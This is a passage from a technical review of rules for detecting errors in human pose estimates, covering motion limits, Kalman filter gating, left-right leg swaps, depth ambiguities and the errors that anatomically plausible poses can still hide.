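These errors appear in each coordinate even when the person stands still. For comparison, a hand that swings 25 cm to either side once a second reaches a peak speed of 1.6 m/s and a peak acceleration of 9.9 m/s². The speed error is less than a quarter of the hand's peak speed, but the acceleration error is about one and a half times its peak acceleration. With an acceleration limit of 20 m/s², about twice the hand's peak, noise alone would push a motionless coordinate over it in about one frame in five.

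An acceleration limit therefore has to be set far too high to separate ordinary movements from slightly impossible ones, but it can still catch a keypoint that is badly wrong for a single frame. A 10 cm error in one frame produces an apparent acceleration of 125 m/s², eight times the noise. It also produces an apparent speed of 2.5 m/s, seven times the noise, but a hand can really move that fast, so a speed limit would have to be set too high to catch the error.

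Speed limits need a margin too. If a wrist can move at 3 m/s, a margin of three standard deviations of the speed error raises the limit to 4.1 m/s at 25 frames a second, or 16 cm per frame. The estimator can then misplace a motionless wrist by up to 16 cm without triggering an alarm. At 100 frames a second, the speed error is four times as large, so the limit has to rise to 7.2 m/s. That is only 7 cm per frame, so the monitor can catch smaller jumps with the faster camera.

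Real errors often last for many frames, and subtracting one frame's position from the next cancels the error they share. If errors in neighbouring frames have a correlation of 0.9, the speed error falls from 0.35 to 0.11 m/s. Speed and acceleration rules also miss steady errors for this reason, because a wrist estimate that is always 10 cm too high still has exactly the right speed and acceleration.

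### Testing against a forecast

Each of these rules contains a simple forecast. The displacement rule assumes that the joint will stay where it was, and the acceleration rule assumes that it will keep its last velocity. A Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking moving objects, forecasts from a velocity averaged over many frames and also calculates the forecast's likely error.

The filter stores an estimate of the keypoint's position and velocity, together with a covariance matrix *P* that describes their uncertainty. For each new frame it moves the position forward by one time step and enlarges *P* to allow for accelerations it cannot foresee. It then compares the measured position *z* with the forecast. Or (2025), in *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters*, sets out the usual test:

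$$\nu = z - H\hat{x}^-, \qquad S = HP^-H^{\mathsf T} + R, \qquad \nu^{\mathsf T} S^{-1} \nu \le \tau$$

Here $\hat{x}^-$ is the forecast, *H* extracts the position from it, and *R* is the covariance of the measurement noise. The difference ν is called the innovation. Dividing by *S* scales the innovation by the expected error, so the test allows a larger innovation when the forecast is uncertain. If the filter's assumptions hold, the result follows a chi-square distribution, which the designer can use to set the threshold τ. For a 2D position, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives 9.21 as the value that 99 per cent of correct measurements stay below.

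For example, suppose the forecast has a standard deviation of 3 cm in each direction and the measurement noise is 1 cm. The combined standard deviation is √(3² + 1²) = 3.2 cm, and the filter accepts any keypoint within √9.21 × 3.2 = 9.6 cm of the forecast. If the filter accepts a measurement, it moves its estimate part of the way towards that measurement; otherwise it keeps the forecast.

*Adaptive Neural Network-based Unscented Kalman Filter for Robust Pose Tracking* (2022) tests each keypoint that a network locates on a spacecraft against a threshold that 99 per cent of correct keypoints should pass. If every measurement fails, it relies on the filter's forecast alone. People have more joints to test, and with 17 keypoints and independent errors, the same threshold would reject at least one correct keypoint in 16 per cent of frames. *Continuous Ground-Truth Construction and a Recovery Policy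 for Air--Water Robotic Tracking* (2026) is stricter because it also requires the network's confidence, the displacement and the change in the target's apparent size to pass their own limits.

The forecast assumes smooth movement, but people sometimes stop or turn abruptly. Martinez Berti, Sánchez Salmerón and Ricolfe Viala (2017), in *4-Dimensional deformation part model for pose estimation using Kalman filter constraints*, put connected joints into one filter, so the forecast for a foot depends on the joint above it. They warn that the forecast can still fail when a joint suddenly changes direction. In the example above, a wrist that stops suddenly from 3 m/s is 12 cm from its forecast position, so the filter rejects a correct measurement.

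Tuning the filter can make this worse. If a designer estimates the measurement noise from a recording that contains only accepted measurements, the largest errors are missing and the estimate is too small. According to a formula derived by Or, a test that accepts 95 per cent of correct 2D measurements makes the variance look 16 per cent smaller than it is. Retuning with that figure tightens the test, which then rejects more good measurements. Dividing the estimate by the known shrinkage factor removes the bias.

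### Recovering after a bad frame

Suppose a wrist's position along one axis is 50, 52, 110, 56 and 58 cm in five successive frames, and the limit is 16 cm per frame. Only the 110 is wrong. The displacements are 2, 58, 54 and 2 cm, so a rule that compares neighbouring frames flags both the bad frame and the good frame after it.

Comparing each frame with the last accepted one fixes this case, since 56 is only 4 cm from 52. But if the person keeps moving during a long run of rejected frames, the next correct position may be farther from the last accepted one than a fixed limit allows, and the monitor could then reject correct poses indefinitely. The limit therefore has to grow with the time since the last accepted pose. For the 3 m/s wrist, it would be 12 cm for each elapsed frame plus 4 cm for noise. After ten frames the limit would be 1.24 m, which excludes very little.

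A Kalman filter widens its limit automatically, because each forecast without a measurement adds uncertainty. *Lightweight 3D LiDAR-Based UAV Tracking* (2026), which tracks drones, uses this property and restarts the track after a set number of misses. The restart keeps the forecast from drifting indefinitely, but it may start from a wrong measurement.

Checking a pose against a short run of frames avoids relying on a single reference frame, which may itself be wrong. *Video-based automatic lameness detection of dairy cows using pose estimation* (2024) compared each keypoint with the median of a three-frame window. One wildly wrong value hardly changes the median, so a good frame still passes when it follows a bad one. The filter flagged 0.21 per cent of keypoints in 272 videos of cows and replaced them with the median. The researchers judged the result by eye because they had no true positions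 for most frames.

A median over three frames is unreliable if two of them are bad. In *A HRNet-based Rehabilitation Monitoring System*, Hung, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found that the estimator HRNet could misplace a keypoint for up to four frames in a row. A median must cover at least nine frames to withstand that. At 25 frames a second, a nine-frame window centred on the frame under test delays the result by 160 milliseconds, more than twice the time that the robot system of Thumm and colleagues needed to process a whole frame. A window of past frames causes no delay, but its median lags behind the movement. For a hand moving steadily at 2 m/s, the median is 40 cm behind, and the limit has to allow for that.

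Hung and colleagues instead used the frames on both sides to distinguish fast movement from error. Patients film their exercises at home, and a server compares each video with the therapist's version. The program first flags displacements more than three standard deviations from the mean and replaces the later position with the average of its neighbours. It then finds every remaining displacement that exceeds a fraction *T* of that keypoint's largest one, and examines the three displacements before it and the three after:

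- Three small displacements followed by three large ones mean that the patient is starting a big movement.
- Three large ones followed by three small ones mean that the movement is ending.
- Six large ones mean that the patient is in the middle of it.

Any other pattern counts as an error, and the program extrapolates a new position from the previous two frames. The frames are about 0.1 seconds apart, so a live version would have to wait 0.3 seconds for each of these decisions.

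The team chose the limit *T* by how well the system judged whether an exercise matched the therapist's. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was highest at 0.915 with *T* = 0.2. It fell to 0.877 with *T* = 0.1, which the team attributed to the program smoothing away too much of the movement. With *T* = 0.5, the program corrected fewer positions and the score was 0.486. The choice of limit can therefore decide whether the whole system is useful, although these scores measure the final judgement of the exercise, not how many of the flagged keypoints were wrong.

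### Left-right swaps

A pose estimator can locate both legs accurately but swap their left and right labels. *BodyBridge* (2026) distinguishes a flip, which exchanges left and right across the whole body, from a switch, in which a single pair of joints is wrong as labelled but correct once its two labels are exchanged.

Swaps are common in recordings of walking. In *Two-dimensional video-based analysis of human gait using pose estimation*, Stenum, Rossi and Roemmich (2021) found left and right limbs swapped in about 5 per cent of OpenPose frames, even though the videos showed healthy people from the side. They corrected the swaps by hand. Sugiyama and colleagues detected reversed legs in 29 per cent of their walkers. Similar errors also occur in videos of falls. For *Validity of multiple human pose estimation tools for measuring knee impact angles*, the researchers inspected 121 videos and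 deleted ankle keypoints from 241 frames and hip keypoints from 100 because of swaps or misidentified body parts.

Anatomical rules are poor at detecting left-right swaps. If the hip, knee and ankle all change sides, the two thighs exchange lengths, and every length, proportion and symmetry rule gives the same result as before the swap. Swapping only the knees and ankles is still hard to detect. If someone stands with hips 20 cm apart and thighs 42 cm long, each estimated thigh runs to the opposite knee and measures 46.5 cm. That is 11 per cent too long, which many length rules would tolerate, and the two thighs are still equal in length.

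The direction the body faces can reveal some swaps in 3D. *BODIESReg* (2026), a program for processing body scans, uses the nose, shoulders and hips to check whether the left-hand landmarks are on the correct side, and swaps the labels if they are not. A leg swap that includes the hips makes the pelvis face backwards while the chest faces forwards, which is impossible. In a 2D side view, however, the two hips nearly coincide, so their order is of little use for detecting a swap.

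In a left-right swap, each ankle label jumps to the other ankle when the swap begins and back when it ends. Between the jumps, the movement looks smooth because each label follows a real leg. If the ankles are 60 cm apart, the apparent speed at 25 frames a second is 15 m/s, and any displacement rule will catch the swap. But estimators are particularly likely to swap the legs when one crosses or hides the other. The ankles are then only a few centimetres apart, so the jump is small. For this reason, Sugiyama and colleagues concluded that reversed legs cannot be detected from the distance a joint moves between frames.

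They used the direction of movement instead. In a normal walk, one ankle swings forwards relative to the body while the other moves back. If the labels swap as the ankles pass each other, each labelled ankle seems to reverse direction. The method flags a frame if an ankle moves steadily one way over the two frames before it and the opposite way over the two frames after it. An ankle also reverses at the end of a normal stride, so the method adds two conditions. The ankle must be within 0.4 trunk lengths of the neck horizontally, and one labelled ankle must stay in front for more than 70 per cent of the gait cycle, since in a normal walk the legs take turns in front.

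The database had no true positions, so Sugiyama and colleagues added artificial errors to clean recordings. Their program found 88.1 per cent of the leg reversals and 95.4 per cent of the jumps, with a specificity of 95.1 per cent across all types of error. They modelled the artificial errors on the types they had defined, so the results for unfamiliar errors could be worse. The method also needs a full gait cycle and two later frames, so it suits recorded videos better than live monitoring.

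### Exchanging the trajectories

Another detector asks which labelling requires less movement. Duvelek, Hoelbling and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of Pose Estimation Models for Automated Kickboxing Technique Analysis Using 2TRAX3*, used it on side-view videos of a double side kick. Let *k* be the ankle of the kicking leg and *s* that of the standing leg, with a bar for the last accepted position. The program exchanges the legs if:

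$$\lVert s_t - \bar{k}\rVert + \lVert k_t - \bar{s}\rVert \;<\; \lVert k_t - \bar{k}\rVert + \lVert s_t - \bar{s}\rVert$$

The program then swaps the heel, knee and hip positions together and uses the corrected positions as the reference for the next frame, so it can correct a long run of swapped frames, including the smooth part in the middle. If an ankle is missing, it uses the knees to decide whether to swap. However, if the first frame is already swapped, the program will preserve the wrong labels.

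The comparison is closest when the legs pass. Suppose the left ankle stays 3 cm higher than the standing right ankle as it moves from 4 cm behind it to 5 cm in front. The total movement is 9 cm with the correct labels and 10.8 cm with swapped labels, so a centimetre or two of noise can reverse the decision. Measuring positions from the hips would be a mistake here, because the ankles would then move in opposite directions, and at an ordinary walking pace the totals could be 8.8 cm for the correct labels and 6 cm for the swapped ones.

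Leg trackers that use laser scanners have the same weakness. In *Improved Leg Tracking Considering Gait Phase and Spline-Based Interpolation during Turning Motion*, a method that matched each leg to the nearest previous position succeeded in only 14 of 28 walking tests and tended to swap the legs during turns.

If the whole recording is available, a monitor can compare each point with a smoothed trajectory instead of the last accepted frame. In *VideoRun2D Demo*, Gomez, Fierrez and colleagues (2026) fitted a smooth curve to each coordinate in videos of sprinters and flagged points that deviated from it by more than three standard deviations. For each flagged point, their program first tries swapping left and right, and uses the smoothed value if that does not help. These corrections reduced average errors in hip and knee angles from 5.83–11.46 degrees to 5.30–9.87 degrees.

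Whether a left-right swap matters depends on the task. In a gait clinic, it can assign a limp to the healthy leg. It doesn't affect a robot that uses only its distance from the nearest hand, but it could cause large errors in a forecast of where each hand will go next.

### Jump filters in kickboxing and mouse tracking

The kickboxing program also looks for a heel that is misplaced in a single frame. It draws a line between the heel's positions in the previous and next frames and measures how far the current position lies to the side of that line. If the distance exceeds 30 per cent of the median length from heel to knee, about 12 cm for a 40 cm lower leg, the program discards the position. Displacement along the line does not trigger the rule, so the program accepts a fast, straight kick but also a heel wrongly placed too far forward on its path. The program interpolates across gaps of up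 to three frames, or an eighth of a second in these videos, and leaves longer ones empty.

Duvelek and colleagues ran the program on 27 videos with four estimators, and compared 17 measurements of each kick with 3D motion capture:

| Estimator | Videos with at least one correction | Videos in which a final measurement changed |
|---|---|---|
| MoveNet | 21 | 14 |
| YOLO11x-Pose | 18 | 10 |
| RTMPose-L | 9 | 2 |
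| ViTPose-L | 9 | 3 |

The checks did not significantly reduce the errors for any estimator or type of measurement. In two of the sixteen comparisons the median error rose, by 0.59 degrees for MoveNet's thigh angles and 2.06 degrees for YOLO11x-Pose's angles between the legs. In several comparisons the error changed in only one to three videos, so a real benefit could have gone undetected. The measurements came from a few key moments in each kick, so corrections elsewhere could not affect them. Duvelek and colleagues recommend using the checks mainly as a diagnostic tool. Alarms were indeed more frequent for two of the estimators, but the team had set the limits by looking at trajectories, partly from the same recordings, and had excluded 17 other videos for poor image quality.

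Jump filters can also select training data, where discarding a good frame does little harm. Ulutas, Pradhan and colleagues (2025), in *High-resolution in vivo kinematic tracking with customized injectable fluorescent nanoparticles*, injected glowing markers into mice to find the true positions of points on the body. They used a network to label a large collection of images and excluded any keypoint that moved more than 30 pixels between neighbouring frames.

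At a scale of about 2.45 pixels per millimetre, the limit of 30 pixels per frame is 12 mm. With frames 35.5 milliseconds apart, that is 0.34 m/s. A running mouse can move its paws faster than this, so the filter may leave fast movements underrepresented in the training set. The filter also misses some errors, because many landmarks on a mouse are only about 10 mm apart and a keypoint that jumps from one to its neighbour stays within the limit.

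The team therefore added a posture check based on principal component analysis, which finds the main ways in which the ten keypoints vary together. A pose is unusual if a few of these patterns cannot reproduce it, even when no keypoint has moved far. They also compared keypoints with the glowing markers and removed any frame in which two keypoints were more than 300 pixels (12 cm) apart. When they tracked only the two knees, they kept the jump filter but dropped the posture check, because two points were too few for it.

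## Plausible is not the same as correct: which errors the rules catch and miss

A correct pose estimate must satisfy the anatomical and kinematic rules. Its forearm must be as long as a real forearm, for example, and its wrist cannot have jumped a metre since the last frame. A wrong estimate can also satisfy every rule, as when a worker reaches to the left and the estimator outputs an equally ordinary reach to the right. An alarm therefore points to an error, but a pose that raises no alarm may still be wrong.

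A rule is a necessary condition for a correct pose only if its limits allow for every body, every movement and every acceptable estimation error. The Liverpool rule, which lets a bone's length change by only 1 per cent, is not a necessary condition, because a pose can break it and still be accurate enough for most tasks.

### How much freedom the rules leave

A skeleton with 17 joints has 17 × 3 = 51 coordinates in 3D. It has 16 segments, and each fixed segment length removes one degree of freedom, so 35 numbers remain free. Rommel and colleagues reach the same count from the other direction. A joint at a fixed distance from its neighbour can lie anywhere on a sphere, and two numbers specify a point on a sphere. With three more numbers for the position of the hips, the total is:

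$$3 + 2 \times 16 = 35 = 51 - 16$$

Symmetry and proportion rules compare lengths, so they remove no more degrees of freedom once every length is fixed. Joint limits narrow the ranges of the 35 numbers but don't fix any of them.

Length rules detect only the part of an error that changes a bone's length. If small random errors are equally likely in every direction, that part makes up 16/51 of the squared error on average, or 31 per cent. The other 69 per cent changes the directions of the bones and leaves their lengths almost unchanged. Moving a wrist 10 cm outwards along a 26 cm forearm makes the forearm 38 per cent longer, but moving it 10 cm sideways makes the forearm only 7 per cent longer, which many length rules would accept.

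A rigid object is much easier to check because its pose has only six free numbers, three for position and three for rotation, however many keypoints it has. With 17 keypoints, its 51 coordinates have to satisfy 45 independent conditions, which miss only 12 per cent of the squared error.

The contrast between rigid objects and people is greater in a 2D image. Eight keypoints on a rigid object have 16 image coordinates but only six degrees of freedom, which leaves ten constraints that a wrong estimate can violate. A person's 17 keypoints have 34 image coordinates, fewer than the 35 degrees of freedom of the 3D pose. This is why bone lengths give only upper limits in 2D.

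*Detecting Pose Estimation Failures via Keypoint Self-Consistency* (Chan, 2026) checks pose estimates for rigid objects against the constraints that a fixed shape imposes. A network locates an object's keypoints in the image, and a standard algorithm calculates the object's rotation and position from them. The program then uses this pose to project the object's known keypoints back into the image and measures how far they land from the network's keypoints. A logistic regression combines these gaps with the distances between keypoints to estimate the probability of an error. On photographs of partly hidden objects, the method detected wrong rotations better than methods that use the network's confidence. The regression needs a small set of labelled examples from the setting where it will run. A person has no fixed shape to project back, so the method does not transfer directly to human poses.

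### Depth reflections

A pose estimate can put the wrist far from its true position without breaking any length rule or joint limit. For example, suppose a camera films a worker from the right, far enough away that perspective hardly matters. The worker's right upper arm hangs down and the forearm points forwards. The forearm is 30 cm long but spans only 24 cm in the image, so the wrist is √(30² − 24²) = 18 cm nearer to the camera than the elbow, with the hand pointing away from the body, or 18 cm farther away, with the hand in front of the belly. These two wrist positions are 36 cm apart, but both give the forearm its correct length. Both are also within the joint limits, because the upper arm has to turn only 37 degrees about its long axis, one way or the other, to reach them.

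Each additional segment doubles the number of possible poses, as *Kinematic Jump Processes For Monocular 3D Human Tracking* (Sminchisescu and Triggs, 2003) shows geometrically. The next joint lies on a sphere centred on the current joint, with a radius equal to the length of the segment between them. The camera's line of sight through the next keypoint generally crosses this sphere at two points, and the program repeats the construction from each. With *n* segments, up to 2ⁿ poses fit the same 2D keypoints, which is 1,024 poses for ten segments and 65,536 for all 16.

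Joint limits remove some of these. If a person stands facing the camera with one shin tilted 37 degrees backwards, the reflected shin tilts 37 degrees forwards. This would be a normal bend only if the thigh turned 180 degrees about its long axis, which no hip allows. A knee rule that distinguishes forwards from backwards will therefore reject the reflection. The elbow is also a hinge, but as Sminchisescu and Triggs point out, rotation of the upper arm lets the forearm point in many more directions. In their example of a forearm and hand, a wrist limit excludes one of the reflected configurations.

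Whether a hip limit catches a reflected thigh also depends on how far the thigh tilts. When someone walks towards the camera, one thigh may tilt 15 degrees forwards and the other 15 degrees backwards. Reflecting both thighs swaps the leading and trailing legs but keeps each hip within its normal range, so the limit misses the error. If a seated person's thigh points at the camera, its reflection would point straight out behind the body, and the limit would exclude it.

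Sminchisescu and Triggs tested how many reflections remain possible under strong joint limits. They used a body model with 34 joint angles and generated 1,024 poses by reflecting segments of both arms and the left leg. An optimiser then adjusted each pose to fit the 2D joints while obeying the joint limits and keeping body parts from passing through each other. All 1,024 poses led to separate solutions. When they reflected segments of both legs and the right arm instead, 1,466 of 1,536 poses did. The poses needed little adjustment, so the limits had excluded very few of them. The tests cover too few starting poses to give a general rate, but they show that joint limits can allow most reflections.

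*A System View of the Recognition and Interpretation of Observed Human Shape* (2015) argues more optimistically that limb geometry and joint limits exclude most ambiguities. If a segment's length is known, its far joint lies on a sphere around the near joint, and a line of sight meets that sphere at only two points. If the length is unknown, the number of possible depths is unlimited. Two choices per segment still allow many poses, so the paper adds a balance rule to reduce them. When a person stands still, the centre of mass has to be above the line between the midpoints of the feet. A monitor could apply this rule to someone standing freely, but it would raise false alarms on people who are walking or leaning on a bench.

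Joint limits are most useful for catching large reflections of the trunk. *Flexible Geometric Guidance for Probabilistic Human Pose Estimation with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes an estimator that generates several 3D poses for each image and steers them towards the 2D keypoints. When a person bent towards or away from the camera, some poses bent the upper body backwards at the hips instead of forwards. These poses matched the 2D keypoints but were physically implausible, so a hip limit could have rejected them.

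An estimator can also reflect the whole body in depth. *C3DPO* (2019) uses an error measure based on the distances between all pairs of joints, which do not change when the body is reflected. Rules that depend only on those distances, including length, proportion, symmetry and unsigned angle rules, therefore cannot detect the error. A signed knee rule can detect it, because the reflected body's knees bend the wrong way. But if the estimator also swaps the left and right labels, the result is an ordinary person facing the opposite direction, which passes every anatomical rule.

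Single-camera estimators also make their largest errors in depth. According to *PoseMoE* (2025), depth accounts for most of the mean per-joint position error (MPJPE). Rommel and colleagues found that the lifting network MixSTE had depth errors twice as large as its errors in the other directions.

### Error classes and rule types

The table below applies to 3D poses. "At the change" means a movement rule can catch the error when it begins or ends, but not in between.

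| Error | Length, proportion and symmetry rules | Joint limits | Movement rules | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stray keypoint | Often | Sometimes | At the change | A large error usually stretches a segment, but the keypoint may stay at the right distance from its neighbour. |
| Jitter | If large | Rarely | If large | The limits have to allow for ordinary noise. |
| Impossible bend | No | Yes | At the change, if sudden | The segments have the right lengths but meet at an impossible angle. |
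| Left-right swap | Rarely | Sometimes | At the change, if the limbs are far apart | Both sides have similar lengths, but the pelvis may face backwards. |
| Depth reflection | No | Sometimes | At the change | The segment keeps its length, and many reflected poses are possible. |
| Whole-body shift | No | No | At the change, if sudden | Every distance within the body stays the same. |
| Slow drift | Only if segments stretch | Rarely | No | Each step is smaller than the limit. |
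| Frozen output | No | No | No | The repeated pose is plausible, and zero speed is below every upper limit. |
| Limbs taken from another person | Often | Sometimes | At the change | The connecting segment is too long unless the two people are close together. |
| Person seen where there is none | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | A random shape may fail, but a mannequin passes. |
| Person missed | No | No | No | There is no pose to test. |

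A monitor can detect a whole-body shift only if it uses positions in the room. Sugiyama and colleagues measured every keypoint relative to the neck, so an error that moves the whole skeleton by half a metre would leave their data unchanged. Such an error may be harmless in a gait clinic, but in a robot cell it changes the estimated distance between the person and the machine.

Slow drift can add up to a large error. At 25 frames a second, a keypoint that drifts by 1 cm per frame is off by half a metre after two seconds. Each step is still far below the wrist displacement limit of 16 cm per frame calculated earlier.

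Detecting frozen output requires a different kind of rule. Noise makes pose estimates vary slightly even when a person is still, so a monitor can raise an alarm when all the coordinates stay exactly the same for several frames. This works only if nothing earlier in the system repeats poses on purpose, for example to fill a gap in the data.

When an estimator combines two people, whether the rules catch the error depends on where the wrong limb joins the body. If it gives one worker the wrist of a colleague two metres away, the forearm is far too long and the pose fails. If the colleague is reaching across and that hand is about a forearm's length from the first worker's elbow, the pose passes. *BodyBridge* describes a related error, the merge, in which the left and right keypoints of a pair collapse together. If both knees and both ankles are placed on the same real leg, the two estimated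 legs have nearly equal lengths, so the pose passes the symmetry rule and the person appears to be standing with their legs together.

Hand estimates are prone to errors that a check on the hand alone cannot detect. *VERA-Hand* (2026) compares four estimators on videos of people gesturing and shows cases where they missed hands or placed them on the forearm or torso. A misplaced hand can still have fingers of normal length, so the monitor also needs a rule that checks the hand's position against the same person's wrist.

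Rules that test a pose cannot catch people the estimator misses. In *Uncovering the Blind Spots of OKS-mAP*, Fan (2026) ran two versions of the estimator YOLO11s-pose on PoseTrack18, a collection of annotated videos, and between 16 and 20 per cent of the annotated people had no matching estimate. A rule could raise an alarm when a tracked person vanishes in the middle of a room, but not when the estimator never detected that person. If the estimator misses everyone, the monitor cannot distinguish the room from an empty one.

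### Estimators that pass by construction

The output of a parametric body model such as SMPL passes every length, proportion and symmetry rule as long as the shape parameters correspond to an ordinary body and stay constant from frame to frame. It passes because of how the model is built, even if the estimator put the limbs in the wrong places.

*Reconstructing Humans with a Biomechanically Accurate Skeleton* (Xia, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that the SMPL-based estimator HMR2.0 had a mean per-joint position error (MPJPE) of 81 mm on 3DPW, a collection of everyday scenes, and 123 mm on yoga poses, even after the hips were aligned. PARE, an older SMPL-based estimator, reached 166 mm on the yoga poses.

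Xia and colleagues found that SMPL-based estimators often exceed real joint limits, so angle rules can still catch some of their errors. Their own estimator, HSMR, uses SKEL, a skeleton with more realistic joints. SKEL has 46 pose parameters, compared with SMPL's 72, and its knee has one angle, which ranges from 0 to 135 degrees. HSMR's error on the yoga poses was 105 mm, 19 mm lower than HMR2.0's, but the two were practically equal on 3DPW. If an estimator also enforces the joint limits, its poses no longer trigger angle alarms, but errors of this size can remain.

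Rommel and colleagues isolated the effect of fixed bone lengths by changing the design of MixSTE and keeping most of the network the same:

| Version | Variation in segment length | Left-right difference | MPJPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original MixSTE, one answer | 9.9 mm | 8.8 mm | 40.9 mm |
| Fixed lengths, one answer | 0.5 mm | 0.3 mm | 44.6 mm |
| Fixed lengths, closest of five answers | 0.5 mm | 0.3 mm | 39.1 mm |

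The version with fixed limb lengths and one answer would pass almost any length or symmetry rule, but it was less accurate than the original because it could no longer reduce its average error by shortening limbs. The five-answer result counts only the answer closest to the true pose, which a live system cannot identify. When the network combined its five answers into one, the error was 42.1 mm.

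A body model can also get bone lengths wrong. Bittner, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Single Camera Human 3D-Kinematics*, built a skeleton into their network D3KE so that it outputs joint angles and bone sizes directly. Its average angle error was 3.5 degrees, compared with 5.7 for a similar network that estimated positions first and fitted a skeleton afterwards. But D3KE's average error in shin length was 35 mm, compared with 10 mm for the other method. A shin that is 35 mm too long is still well within the human range, so only a measurement of that person would reveal the error.

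An error in bone length can cause an error in joint angle. Suppose a person has a 42 cm thigh and a 40 cm shin, and the knee is bent 30 degrees. The hip and ankle are then 79.2 cm apart. If the estimator makes the shin 3.5 cm too long but puts the hip and ankle in the right places, it has to bend the knee 44 degrees. The skeleton is anatomically normal, but the knee angle is off by 14 degrees, which exceeds the 12-degree limit that Leuthold and colleagues cite for physiotherapy.

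A plausible skeleton that closely matches the observed points can still have the wrong joint angles. In *SmoCap*, a study of laboratory motion capture, Li and Sugita (2026) fitted the same skeleton to skin markers on six people, once with the standard program OpenSim and once with their own method, and compared the results with moving X-ray images of the knee. OpenSim matched the markers more closely, with an error of 8.8 mm compared with 19.1 mm. It had more freedom to fit them because it could adjust their positions on the model. But its knee orientation was less accurate, with an error of 7.5 degrees compared with 5.8, and their own method was better in 24 of 28 trials.

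### The Nagoya audit

Sugiyama and colleagues at Nagoya University compiled the largest catalogue of rule violations in pose estimates, defining ten types of anomaly in the OpenPose data on 10,307 walkers. The table shows the percentage of walkers with each anomaly and the percentage of artificial errors that the team's program found.

| Anomaly | What the program flags | Walkers affected | Artificial errors found |
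|---|---|---|---|
| Undetected part | A keypoint far outside the body's normal extent, often on the side hidden from the camera | 20.5% | 73.0% |
| Leg length | Legs that suddenly become far too short or too long | 14.8% | 71.1% |
| Shoulder distance | Shoulders too far apart for a side view | 16.1% | 85.2% |
| Ankle distance | A stride outside the central 95 per cent | 11.6% | 93.0% |
| Range of motion | A hip or knee angle outside the central 95 per cent | 69.4% | 82.4% |
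| Centre of gravity | Hips, knees and ankles too far from a vertical line through the neck | 6.3% | 79.3% |
| Swapped legs | Left and right legs exchanged | 29.0% | 88.1% |
| Jump | A keypoint that moves too far between frames | 93.4% | 95.4% |
| Ground contact | Both feet far above or below the expected ground level | 2.1% | 89.4% |
| Low reliability | A keypoint in the lower of two groups of confidence scores | 43.2% | Not reported |

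The frequencies for undetected parts, jumps and low reliability cover only the legs. They rise to 97.7, 99.7 and 100 per cent, respectively, when the whole body is included.

The database contained no true positions, so these frequencies count rule violations, not errors. Sugiyama and colleagues took the limits for the range-of-motion rule from the walkers' own data, so 5 per cent of the angles fell outside them however accurate OpenPose was. If the angles in 25 frames were independent, 72 per cent of walkers would break the limit for any given joint at least once, even without estimation error. Neighbouring frames are similar, so the share would be lower, but an unknown part of the 69.4 per cent comes from how the rule is defined.

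The frequencies also omit wrong poses that break no rule. Removing the anomalies lowered the average range of movement at the right hip from 60 degrees to 52, but body-worn sensors in a separate study of walking had measured 40. The researchers attribute much of the gap to OpenPose's simplified skeleton, which measures the hip angle from a line to the neck rather than from the axis of the trunk. Limits taken from the same data include any bias that affects every walker.

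Removing the anomalies also reduced the variation between walkers. The standard deviation of the right knee's maximum angle fell from 21.8 to 9.6 degrees. Discarding extreme values narrows the spread of any set of measurements, whether or not the values were wrong, so this drop alone is not evidence that the estimates became more accurate.

The team simulated 10,000 walkers, each with 25 frames, by adding errors to samples from the database at the observed frequencies. Overall, the program found 82.6 per cent of the errors, with a specificity of 95.1 per cent. If that specificity applies to each keypoint in each frame, a walker whose 18 keypoints were all correct throughout would cause about 22 false alarms.

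The simulation had no error category for a leg in a plausible but wrong position. If such errors are common in real recordings, the program finds less than 82.6 per cent of all errors.

*Metamorphic Testing for Pose Estimation Systems* (2025) presents another way to look for failures without true positions, by checking whether the output changes as expected when the input changes. For example, a mirrored photograph should produce a mirrored pose. The method found failures in MediaPipe Holistic on two datasets, using rules that testers can choose for each application. Satisfying these rules also doesn't guarantee a correct pose, because an estimator can make the same mistake on both versions of an image.

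### Errors in newer estimators

Newer estimators still make many of the same errors as OpenPose. *Joint angle based learning to refine kinematic human pose estimation* (2025) reports jitter in the output of both HRNet and ViTPose++ on a video of a sprint. In three frames, confusion between the left and right legs caused large errors. ViTPose++ got fewer frames wrong than HRNet. Gomez and colleagues tested versions of ViTPose and RTMPose on sprinters and found missing points, left-right confusion and misplaced keypoints at the knees and ankles.

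Fan compared two YOLO11s-pose models and two sizes of ViTPose on collections of annotated photographs. In every combination of model and dataset, the angle error was larger when the elbow or knee was hidden. Anatomical rules may well accept these guesses, as with legs behind a desk.

Fan also measured how often keypoints jump in the PoseTrack18 videos. A jump is a movement between frames of more than 5 per cent of the person's size in the image, defined as the square root of the area of the surrounding box. For a person in a box 180 cm high and 60 cm wide, the threshold is 5.2 cm per frame, or 1.3 m/s at 25 frames a second. A swinging leg moves faster than this in an ordinary walk, so the count includes real movements as well as errors. ViTPose had a lower jump rate than the YOLO models when all were given each person's true location in the image.

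Smooth output breaks fewer movement rules, but it is not necessarily more accurate. In *Evaluation of Pose Estimation Systems for Sign Language Translation*, the body-model estimator SMPLest-X had the lowest median jitter on one of the test collections, but jitter does not measure whether the estimator placed the hands correctly. Fan measured both smoothness and accuracy, and found that a standard smoothing filter reduced the jump rate of the two YOLO models by 9 to 10 per cent but changed their average precision, on a scale from 0 to 1, by no more than 0.0002.

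## Writing rules that a program can check

A rule such as "the knee must not bend more than 150 degrees" can produce two kinds of alarm. If the limit describes what a human knee can do, a pose that exceeds it is a bad estimate and the system should reject it. If a therapist set the limit, the same pose may be accurate, and the system should tell the person to bend less. The designer has to decide which kind of limit applies before writing the rule.

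### Faults in the estimate and faults in the exercise

Vogelgesang, Soltani and colleagues (2026), in *StretchBot*, describe a robot coach whose pose rules are all about the person. It leads people through three stretches and checks them with keypoints from MediaPipe Pose:

- For arms above the head, both wrists and both elbows must be higher in the image than the nose, and the wrists must be less than 0.3 image widths apart.
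- For touching the toes, at least one wrist must be within 0.4 of an ankle, again as a fraction of the image.
- For leaning sideways, the line from the middle of the hips to the middle of the shoulders must tilt more than 15 degrees from vertical.

Every frame that passes the check adds a thirtieth of a second to a timer, and the stretch is complete when the timer reaches five seconds. If the pose fails for more than 40 seconds, the timer goes back to zero and the robot speaks a correction.

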